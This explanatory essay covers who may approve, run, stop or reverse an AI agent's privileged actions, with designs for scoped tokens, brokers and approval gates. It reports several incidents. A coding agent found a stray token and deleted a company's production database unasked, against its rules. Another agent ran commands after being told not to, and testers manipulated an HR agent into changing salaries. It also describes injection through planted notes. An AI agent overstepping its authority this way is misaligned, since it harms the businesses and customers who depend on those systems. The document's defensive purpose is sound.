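# Who may approve, carry out, stop or reverse an AI agent's privileged actions

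## Privileged actions and the rights to approve, carry out, stop and reverse them

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, with limited human intervention. Companies at first used AI models mostly to write text and answer questions, but many now also let agents act on their systems. Some of those actions are privileged, meaning that they change accounts, credentials, security settings or live systems that other people depend on.

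Account recovery is a familiar example of a privileged action. A customer loses her phone and cannot sign in, so an agent resets her login. If the person asking is an impostor, the agent has given away somebody else's account. Attackers have used account recovery to take over Instagram accounts. Agents also change credentials. For example, an agent may replace the secret key that a shop's software uses for its payment service. Any program that still relies on the old key stops working when the agent retires it. Other privileged actions affect production, the live system and data that customers use. An agent told to clear out unused storage may delete the live database instead of a test copy. An agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS.

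### How an agent acts on other systems

The model inside an agent only produces output. A surrounding program reads part of that output as an instruction to use a tool, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next step. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom lists the parts of such a system: the model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. Many tools work by calling an API (application programming interface), the set of commands one program accepts from another. A cloud provider's API may include commands to create and delete databases.

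Before running a command, a system normally checks a credential, a secret or cryptographic proof that it accepts as grounds for access. A person might type a password. Software more often presents an API key, which is a long secret string, or a token, which a service can issue for a limited purpose and time. A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, so a token might let its holder read invoices but not refund them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two technologies that connect agents to these checks. OAuth is a standard for generating and delivering tokens. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a consistent way to find and use tools, and relies on OAuth for authorisation.

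Keys and tokens are weak evidence of who is using them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that API keys give broad access without scopes, and that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. A valid token also doesn't show that anyone intended the action. A database service will normally run a delete command that comes with the right token, whether an engineer wanted the deletion or the model misread a name.

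### Five rights over one action

Permission to run a command is only one of the rights that matter. Someone can start an action by requesting it. Someone can approve it, which means deciding whether the request goes ahead. Whoever carries it out holds the credential that makes the change. Stopping it means halting it after it has started but before its point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent or fully undo its effect. Reversing it means restoring the earlier state or, where that is impossible, ordering something that makes up for the change. A company that wanted to delete an unused database could give each right to a different holder:

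| Right | Possible holder | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | AI agent | Finds a database that looks unused and requests its deletion |
| Approve | Engineer responsible for the database | Checks its name and contents, then accepts or refuses |
| Carry out | Deployment service | Holds the only token whose scope includes deletion, and runs approved requests |
| Stop | Engineer on call | Cancels the job during a 24-hour waiting period |
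| Reverse | Backup administrator | Restores the data from a copy that the agent cannot reach |

One actor often holds several of these rights. An agent with an administrator's key can both request the deletion and carry it out, and if there is no approval step, no one else decides whether it happens. Stopping or reversing an action takes more than permission. The engineer on call has to learn of the deletion in time to cancel it, and the backup administrator needs a backup to restore from. The intervention window is the time available for stopping an action, from its start to its point of no return.

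According to course slides from UT Austin, approval exists only where somebody builds it. Scheduled jobs and other unattended systems have no person to ask, and a permission prompt in the agent's own software never appears when a separate program calls the outside service directly. The slides recommend that the agent prepare the exact action, with its targets and values, and that a person release it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, similarly says that an agent may prepare a wire transfer or reconcile invoices but should not approve the payment or release the funds.

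People divided authority this way long before AI agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described a human airline reservation agent who could make and cancel bookings but could not print a passenger list. The airline might withhold that power so that a police request for a list would go to the right level of management.

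"Authority routing" describes the rules and technical controls that determine who holds each of these rights and where a request goes. It is not a standard or an established security term. Existing standards cover parts of the problem, such as how to issue a token, but an organisation has to cover the rest with its own approval rules, rotas and backup arrangements.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

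The right to reverse is more useful for some actions than for others. Computer scientists studied this problem in databases long before anyone applied it to agents. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, separated "protected" actions, which a system can undo, from "real" actions, which it cannot, such as operating a cash dispenser or moving an aircraft's wing surfaces. He also counted committing a transaction as a real action, because once a database has committed a change, only a further transaction can alter its effects. If an employer underpays someone, for example, the remedy is a second payment. Gray called this a compensating transaction and compared it to bookkeeping, where accountants leave the mistaken entry in place and add a correcting one.

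*Revisable by Design* (2026) restates the distinction for agents in terms of the world state, meaning everything outside the agent that its actions have changed. An action *a* is reversible if some inverse action *a*⁻¹ exists such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

An action is reversible if doing it and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such further action exists or if taking it would require too much money or effort. Renaming a file is normally reversible, charging a customer twice is compensable with a refund, and sending a confidential document to a stranger is irreversible.

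In live systems, the same command can fall into different classes depending on how the system is set up. That makes it hard to treat the class as a fixed property of the command, as these definitions seem to, or to know the share of reversible actions in a task before it begins, as *Revisable by Design* assumes. Suppose an agent deletes a company's order database at five in the afternoon. If the hosting provider keeps deleted databases for a week before erasing them, the company can recover everything if somebody notices within the week. If the only copy is last night's backup, the company can restore most of the data but must reconstruct a day's orders from emails and payment records, which is compensation. If the backups were in the database's own storage and the command removed both, the loss may be permanent.

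*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, the actor must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Handing an account to the wrong person fails the last requirement. Support staff can lock the account again in a minute, but the impostor has already read the messages.

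Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has five classes of action, each with a default policy. An agent may act freely if the action has no effect on outside state, and may act and then notify someone if the effect is restorable. It should ask before a compensable action unless it has a pre-approved budget, and ask every time before an action that is hard to recover from. It should never take an irreversible action autonomously. The hard-to-recover class covers actions whose recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort, including changes to access and credentials. Account recovery and key replacement therefore need approval each time under this policy, even where the technical change is easy to undo.

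Their experiments show how recovery can fail even when an undo command exists. In one, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with both edits removed only the agent's change. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In a small database, deleting a table that the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a careless check would miss the loss. These were small local tests with one writer at a time, and they don't show how often recovery fails in real companies. They are still evidence against fixing an action's class in advance,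 because nobody can know what colleagues will write after the agent acts.

People also disagree about the classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. They rated 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could perform the recovery. A deployer (the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations) can settle that question for its own systems, which isn't possible in a general list of tools.

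### The older principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. An agent that writes sales reports needs only to read the sales database, so giving it a token that can also delete the database breaks the rule, even if the agent never uses that power.

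Separation of duties is meant to keep one actor from controlling a whole process. Its classic statement for computer systems is David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, which uses the example of a purchase. One employee authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice and another authorises payment, so a false payment would require several people to conspire. The paper's basic rule is that a person who can create or certify a transaction procedure should not be able to execute it. For privileged actions, separation of duties usually means that whoever requests an action may not approve it. Agents make it easy to follow this rule in form without dividing control. If an engineer tells an agent to request a deletion and then approves the request, the log contains two identities,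 but one person made both decisions.

The two-person rule requires two people for a single step. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "separation of privilege" and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys, and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to complete the step. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a related modern control, which checks the code and configuration that enter the company's production systems. It limits what one employee's access can do to user data, whether the employee is malicious, the account is stolen or the access was granted by mistake. Google has also worked to remove direct human access to production, so that engineers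 make changes through automated tools with approval from several parties.

When an action requires two parties to agree, the protection depends on the two failing independently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, with a human approver added when the stakes are high. The human adds protection because two agents built on the same model may well be misled by the same document.

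Strict rules can also do harm in an emergency if the person entitled to act cannot get in. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from the medical equipment trade associations' Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, proposed emergency access to medical systems for cases where normal authentication fails. The term, which comes from the glass over a fire alarm, is now also used in health record systems for access to restricted charts. According to the American Medical Association, the user enters extra authentication information and a specific reason, and security or compliance staff track each access. Break-glass access thus replaces prior approval with later review. This is reasonable when a doctor needs to read a chart, but it works poorly for deleting a database because the review would begin after the data was gone. It also suits agents badly, because an agent that can break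 the glass on its own judgment can use emergency access at any time.

### What agents change

Conventional automation also changes live systems unattended, but engineers write its steps in advance and can read them. An agent chooses its steps while it runs. NIST's post describes agents trying several paths to a goal and using unexpected tools or data, with damage that can include deleting whole datasets or codebases. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximize uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. It also warns that an agent may act differently when given instructions that look identical, so a successful trial is limited evidence about the next run.

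This makes least privilege harder to apply. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Broad permissions cover needs that may never arise, but narrow permissions stop the agent partway through legitimate work. One answer is to grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that companies often review employees' privileges every quarter, whereas large populations of short-lived agents need real-time enforcement. Cloudflare sells security services and has an interest in that conclusion, but Saltzer and Schroeder had already called for something close to it. Their principle of complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, and they were sceptical of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

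The speed and volume of an agent's actions make the other rights harder for people to exercise. One instruction can set off several tasks, each of which touches databases, source code and ticketing systems. The joint guidance notes that agents can outpace human monitoring, which leaves less time to intervene usefully. But people who are asked to approve every step begin to click "allow" by habit. The guidance therefore recommends that deployers sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval.

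Official advice on how far to let agents take privileged actions is still unsettled. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most privileged actions. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for NIST's project on the subject, gives deploying code to production as an example of what enterprises want from agents ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues drew over 600 formal responses. The project was still collecting comments in November.

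## How an agent comes to hold more power than anyone meant to give it

Systems usually check only the credential that comes with a command, so an agent that can reach a deletion token can delete data even if the company gave that right to someone else. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses.

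### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April, the day after the deletion. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

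The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent sent Railway a single volumeDelete command with the ID of a volume that held the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane quoted a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could find was three months old, and PocketOS restored it. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could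 recover the data.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data about 30 minutes after Crane reached its chief executive, Jake Cooper, that Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway could therefore have reversed the deletion from the start, but its customer did not know this for two days.

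### Could PocketOS have used a weaker token?

Crane and Railway disagreed about who was to blame for the token's broad power. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. An account token works everywhere its owner has access, a workspace token works in one workspace, and a project token works in one project and can be narrower still. Railway also offers OAuth, which lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

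Railway's documentation contradicts part of Crane's claim. An August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that work in a single environment, such as staging or production. Crane was right about operations, though. In the current documentation, *Public API*, account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and only OAuth tokens have permissions that depend on what a user approved. In September 2026, a customer, 0xsikipon, reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that even a project token can delete the volumes in its environment.

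A token confined to staging would probably have stopped the agent, because it would not have worked on a production volume. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, and those domains probably belonged to the live service. If so, the narrowest ordinary token that could manage them would have been a production project token, which could also delete production volumes. The lack of a limit on which operations a token could perform therefore mattered more than Crane's mistake about environments.

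Customers struggled to choose the right token and lacked finer limits on what tokens could do. Another customer, jjao, explained in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* that leaving the workspace field blank creates an account token, and called this "slightly unintuitive". Because a blank field produces the most powerful credential, customers will create many tokens that are too powerful. mariocodesforfun started a forum thread asking for read-only access, and someone replied that tokens should inherit the user's own access. A later participant wanted read-only tokens specifically for work with AI agents. Railway now advises customers to choose the narrowest token that does the job.

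### Effective authority and how to compute it

Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane answered, as ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported. The distinction may matter for blame, but it made no difference to what the agent could do. An agent's effective authority is everything it can do with all the credentials and tools it can reach, whatever its owners intended. Let *C* be the set of credentials the agent can reach and *T* the set of tools it can use. For each credential or tool *x*, let *P*(*x*) be the set of operations that *x* permits, each paired with the resource it acts on. Then the effective authority *E* is the union

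*E* = ⋃ *P*(*c*) for all *c* in *C*, together with ⋃ *P*(*t*) for all *t* in *T*

Tools need their own term because a tool may use a credential that the agent isn't given. For example, an agent with an email tool can send messages without having the mail server's password.

Because *E* is a union, a narrow credential gives no protection while a broad one is within reach. The agent at PocketOS had a staging task, but the domain token put the whole Railway account into *E*. A deployer can work out *E* for its own agent as follows:

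1. List every credential the agent can reach. This includes the ones somebody gave it and any in files, environment variables, saved browser sessions or logs that it can read.
2. Write down the operations each credential allows and the resources it covers. Take these from the provider's documentation or a safe test, because the purpose for which somebody created a credential is no guide to its powers.
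3. Look for operations that yield more credentials, such as creating a token or reading a store of secrets. Add those credentials to the list and repeat the second step until the list stops growing.
4. For each dangerous operation, list every route to it, such as a dashboard, a command-line program, an API or an agent's tool, and note the checks on each route.
5. Compare the result with what the task requires, and remove whatever the task doesn't need.

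At PocketOS, the first two steps would have revealed a token that could delete production volumes. The fourth would have shown that Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its dashboard, but carried out one requested through the API immediately. Someone who knew only the dashboard would have thought deletion much safer than it was. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

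Operations that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination, so even a complete list of them can understate the danger. Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk when somebody reviews it alone, but together they let the agent combine data across systems and take actions that no one authorised as a whole. An agent that can read customer records and send email can send those records to a stranger, although neither permission alone allows this. Reviewers have to look for such sequences as well as for single harmful commands.

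The result of this calculation also goes out of date. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a "Reader" role and later want it to fix the problems it finds, so they add broad write access without redesigning the role. A token can also gain power without anyone changing it. DigitalOcean's full-access scope automatically expands to cover new commands as the company adds them, though its *Scopes for API Tokens* also lists scopes that each allow one kind of action on one type of resource, which is the limit Crane wanted from Railway. Deployers therefore need to repeat the calculation when an agent gets a new tool, when its task changes, or when a provider adds features.

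### Three ways to hold authority

The calculation shows what an agent can do, but not whose authority it uses. The choice of authority affects the agent's limits and what investigators can learn afterwards.

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to borrow a person's credentials. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one token for another, calls this impersonation. When one party impersonates another, the receiving system cannot tell them apart. A borrowed credential usually lets the agent do everything its owner can, and the logs list its actions under the owner's name. Railway treated the PocketOS command as it would have treated one from an engineer or an automated deployment job.

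Another option is to give the agent its own account and permissions. Microsoft recommends this, along with a named human owner and a stated purpose for each agent. The agent's actions then appear under its own name in the logs, and the company can disable it without locking a person out. But the agent's permissions stay the same whoever is asking. If an agent is allowed to edit every employee's record, anyone who can talk to it may be able to get a record edited.

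Delegation records the identities of both the user and the agent. Suppose an employee asks an agent to look up an order. The agent's software sends two tokens to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The subject token identifies the employee, and the actor token identifies the agent. If the server's policy allows this, the server issues a new token whose subject is the employee. The new token also contains an "act" (actor) claim, a labelled statement that names the agent. The order system can then identify the employee and the agent acting for her, and apply rules about both. The employee's original token can also contain a "may_act" claim, which names in advance who may act for her.

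Developers can easily lose this benefit by accident. The actor token is optional in the standard, and a request without one can only produce impersonation. A developer who leaves it out still gets a working token, but that token names only the employee. Microsoft reports that teams often cannot tell whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. They discover the problem after an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

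### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents often hand part of a task to another agent. Each transfer should pass on less authority than the giver holds, because the sub-agent has a smaller job. Suppose that Priya, a finance manager at an online shop, asks a billing agent to deal with a customer's complaint that the shop charged him twice. The billing agent asks a comparison agent to find the duplicate:

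| Step | Holder | Permitted operations | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya | Read and edit all invoices, refund any customer | While she has the job |
| 2 | Billing agent | Read this customer's invoices, refund him up to £50 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | Comparison agent | Read this customer's invoices for March | 5 minutes |

If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets of permitted operations at each step, then *A*₃ ⊂ *A*₂ ⊂ *A*₁. A document that misleads the comparison agent might make it report the wrong invoice, but it can't make that agent issue a refund. The main contents of the comparison agent's token could look like this:

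```
{
  "sub": "priya@shop.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read:customer-4417:march",
  "act": {
    "sub": "comparison-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim names the agent now acting, and the one inside it names the agent that acted before.

Cloudflare's design is a practical way to set the limit at each step. Someone first approves a template for each type of task. When a task starts, the system grants only what the template, the user's authority and the agent's authority all permit, and then applies any rules set by the owner of the data. Railway's OAuth service does something similar on a small scale. If an application requests administrator access to a workspace and the user is only a member, the token gives member-level access.

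Token exchange doesn't automatically reduce authority. The standard by Jones and colleagues lets a client request a narrower token, but the authorisation server decides what to issue, and it could give the comparison agent all of Priya's powers. Under the standard, the receiving service must also ignore earlier actors when it decides on access. In the example, the invoice system would consider Priya, the scope and the comparison agent, and treat the billing agent's name as information only. Any limit on the billing agent must therefore already be in the scope of the token that reaches the invoice system.

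The standard also does not make the new token expire when the old one does. If Priya's token becomes invalid, the comparison agent's may keep working unless the organisation has built a way to cancel both. Short lifetimes reduce the problem, which is one reason to give the sub-agent a token that lasts five minutes even when Priya's own access lasts for years.

Longer chains of actors are even harder to check. The 2020 standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges, according to Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), whose draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* proposes some. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), finds no consistent way to represent agents that act for people across different types of token. For now, nested "act" claims are useful for tracing who did what within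 one well-run system, but a service at another company has no standard way to verify them.

All of this governs only what one agent passes to another, and the sub-agent may also have power from other sources. If the comparison agent has a standing token that allows refunds, it can issue them however narrow Priya's grant was.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse its authority on behalf of someone who has none. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory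 also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

The compiler worked as its programmers had intended. It had authority from two sources but no way to specify which one it was using. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers might have good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, and soon found applications that needed more than two.

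Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and also grants permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not pass one to the compiler.

*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes a 2025 internal security test at ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes. The company's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, told *Analytics India Magazine* that testers talked an agent built for routine human resources requests into changing employees' salaries. The agent was not supposed to change pay, but it had access to a function that could write to the compensation database. This is a second-hand report of an interview, and it omits how many attempts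 the testers needed and whose identity the agent used.

The remedy that would have worked depends on that last detail. If the agent acted under its own identity, delegation could have blocked the change, because an ordinary employee has no authority over salaries to delegate. If a payroll manager had been using the agent, the manager's authority would have covered the change, and only a limit on the agent's task, such as read-only access to leave balances, would have prevented it.

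An attacker can also use one agent to reach another that has more access. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* covers research by the security company AppOmni into ServiceNow's default settings, which let agents discover and recruit each other. The attacker gets a harmless-looking request to the first agent, which then enlists the second. ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and clarified its documentation about the risks.

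In the PocketOS failure, by contrast, the agent deleted the volume by mistake while holding far too much authority. No attacker or low-ranking user tricked it. A tighter limit on the agent itself would have helped, but checking who was behind the request would not, because that person was entitled to delete the database.

### Narrow scopes, short-lived credentials and brokers

Narrow scopes are the most direct remedy, since they remove operations from an agent's effective authority. Microsoft recommends limiting access by place, type of data and operation, and using separate roles for reading and writing. These limits depend on what the provider offers, and people may return to broad tokens when the limits block ordinary work. 0xsikipon complained that Railway's project tokens could delete a volume but couldn't rename one, so an automated job that renamed volumes had to use a more powerful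 token.

A task credential expires when the task ends. Cloudflare describes an agent that compares a payment processor's nightly report with two of a company's ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Its credential names the report, the two ledgers and the few other operations the task may need, and lasts ten minutes. Microsoft similarly recommends that an agent keep one identity but get extra privileges only while a task requires them. If somebody steals a task credential from a log the next day, it no longer works. The domain token at PocketOS, by contrast, was long-lived and still valid when the agent found it.

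A short credential lifetime does little to prevent harm during the task. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a ten-minute credential with the same powers would still have allowed it. The credential's scope has to prevent the wrong action, and its expiry then prevents later use of the powers within that scope.

A broker is separate software that keeps secrets away from the agent. The agent asks for an operation, and the broker checks the request, adds the credential and sends it on. In Cloudflare's design, the token also works only with a cryptographic key that the model never receives, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. DPoP, an existing standard for this, requires the sender to prove with every request that it has the key. Cloudflare notes that the proof covers the request's type and address but not its contents.

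This gap would matter a lot at a company like Railway, whose API receives every command at one address. A proof attached to a request to rename a volume would look the same as one attached to a request to delete it. The broker therefore has to read the command itself and send exactly the version it approved.

A broker can also become a confused deputy, since it holds powerful credentials and takes requests from a model that an attacker may have misled. Cloudflare reduces this danger by giving the agent very specific tools. At the end of the billing comparison, the agent submits an identifier for a stored result, and the system posts that result to one fixed channel in a fixed format, so the agent can't choose another recipient or add free text. The identifier resembles one of Hardy's capabilities because it refers to one result and can't be used for anything else.

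Cloudflare's design also takes permissions away as a task proceeds. In its example, someone has planted a note in a ledger telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case with the processor. The agent was originally allowed to open such cases, but the system withdrew that permission before giving it the processor's report, so the attempt fails. This addresses the dangerous combinations that Microsoft describes, but also blocks some legitimate work. Cloudflare gives no measurements of how often the design stops attacks.

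A broker protects only the routes that pass through it. Railway offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, no token stored on disk and a fixed set of tools. An agent that uses this connection may still be able to read an old token in a file and send a command straight to the API, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that with this connection "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong. Deployers also have to remove stray credentials and control which outside addresses the agent can reach. Cloudflare recommends putting every outbound connection through such a control.

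An agent shared by people with different permissions can leak information between them. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, the agent could give Bob an answer based on Alice's documents. Limiting the agent to what both may see avoids the leak but makes it less useful to Alice. Cloudflare says it knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem.

### Written instructions as a barrier

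PocketOS had given its agent written rules. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, the agent produced a text that quoted some of them and listed how it had broken them. The quoted rules included an instruction never to guess and a ban on "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the deletion was a command to Railway's API, so the second rule, read literally, didn't cover it. Most engineers would have understood that a ban on destroying code history also applied to a customer database. The agent's text, produced after the volume was deleted, drew the same conclusion.

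That text is weak evidence about why the agent acted. A model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards even if the action had a different cause, and Cloudflare warns against treating a model's report as the authoritative record. The command and the written rules are better evidence, because they show that the agent deleted the volume despite an instruction to check before acting.

Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. Microsoft and Cloudflare agree with him. All three have an interest in this view, since Crane was blaming his suppliers and the two companies sell access controls. But their argument rests on how these systems work, which anyone can check. Railway's API received a valid token and a command, but it did not receive PocketOS's rules and had no means of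 applying them.

One failure can't show how often instructions fail. For rare but severe harm, however, even a low rate may be too high. Suppose an agent breaks a rule against deleting live data once in every 5,000 tasks on average, and a company runs 10,000 tasks a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in the year is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.86

or about 86 per cent. The rate here is invented, but the calculation explains why good behaviour in a few hundred trials would be poor grounds for leaving a deletion token within reach.

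Software restrictions can fail too. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the failure to a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves. A restriction in the agent's own software is therefore safer if the service that receives the command also enforces one.

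Instructions are still worth writing because they make some mistakes less frequent and can express distinctions that a token's scope can't, such as "delete only volumes that nobody has used since March". An agent that clears out old storage must have some way to get volumes deleted, and no scope can guarantee that it picks the right ones. The company can leave that choice to the model or require someone else to approve each deletion before the command runs.

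## How a request is sent to someone entitled to approve it

An agent can propose a deletion without having the power to carry it out. Someone else then decides, provided the request reaches a person entitled to approve it and that person's answer controls what runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of pause for approval. In the paper's tests, a pause often protected less than it appeared to, because the agent, or someone who had taken it over, could influence the request, the answer or the command that ran afterwards.

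### The path of one request

Suppose an agent at an online shop finds a storage volume, prod-007, that no program has read for three months. In a well-designed system, its request to delete the volume goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a call to the deletion tool, with prod-007 as the target. It has no token that can delete volumes.
2. An enforcement point, which is a program outside the model, intercepts the call before it reaches the hosting provider.
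3. A policy engine compares the call with written rules and classifies it.
4. The engine permits the call, denies it or sends it to a person. If a person has to decide, the enforcement point stores the exact call.
5. The approver answers, and the enforcement point checks that the answer is genuine, still valid and about this call.
6. The enforcement point runs the stored call with its own credential.
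7. It records the call, the rule that applied, the approver and the result.

Interception protects the shop only if the agent has no other route to the hosting provider. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) puts a proxy between the agent and its tools, and the tool servers accept connections only from that proxy. A hosting company's customer usually can't restrict the company's API in this way, so it has to keep deletion tokens out of the agent's reach.

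*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment, sends the request to designated approvers, and later resumes from the saved copy. Saving the call matters because approvers may take minutes or hours to answer. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on to the user. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines the pause more broadly, as a stop in execution until a higher authority responds. That authority may be a person, another workflow or an agent with more authority.

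Racioppi's proxy records denials as well as approvals. Each record includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could still suppress recent entries before the system sends its next timestamped checkpoint to an outside service.

### A rule that permits, escalates or denies

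To decide what happens to a call, Mandato's proxy consults a mandate, a digitally signed document that sets out what an agent may do and on whose behalf. The mandate has a period of validity, general conditions such as working hours, and a list of grants. Each grant names a tool, limits the tool's parameters and may set a quota. It also has one of three oversight classes: "auto" calls run directly, "confirm" calls need a person's agreement, and the proxy refuses "forbid" calls but keeps them in the log. For a call *c* and a chain of mandates *M*, the decision δ is:

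```
            PERMIT      if an admissible grant has the class auto
δ(c, M) =   ESCALATE    if an admissible grant has the class confirm
            DENY        otherwise
```

A grant is admissible only if every signature in the chain is valid, the call falls within the mandate's dates and meets its conditions, the tool matches, every parameter is within its limits, and the quota has room left.

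Suppose the shop's head of infrastructure signs a mandate for the storage agent that applies on weekdays from 09:00 to 17:00. One grant lets the agent delete volumes whose ID starts with "stg-" (for staging), with the class auto and a quota of five a day. Another covers volumes whose ID starts with "prod-", with the class confirm and a quota of one a day. The rule then gives these decisions:

| Proposed call | Time | Decision | Reason |
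|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stg-118 | Tuesday, 10:00 | Permit | The staging grant has the class auto |
| Delete prod-007 | Tuesday, 10:05 | Escalate | The production grant has the class confirm |
| Delete prod-009 | Tuesday, 15:00, after the deletion of prod-007 | Deny | The day's quota has run out |
| Delete prod-012 | Saturday, 02:00 | Deny | The mandate does not apply at weekends |
| Create an API token | Wednesday, 11:00 | Deny | No grant covers it |

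These limits depend on the volume's ID, not on how the agent describes the volume. An agent that mistook a live volume for a test copy would still need approval to delete it, as long as the shop had labelled its volumes correctly.

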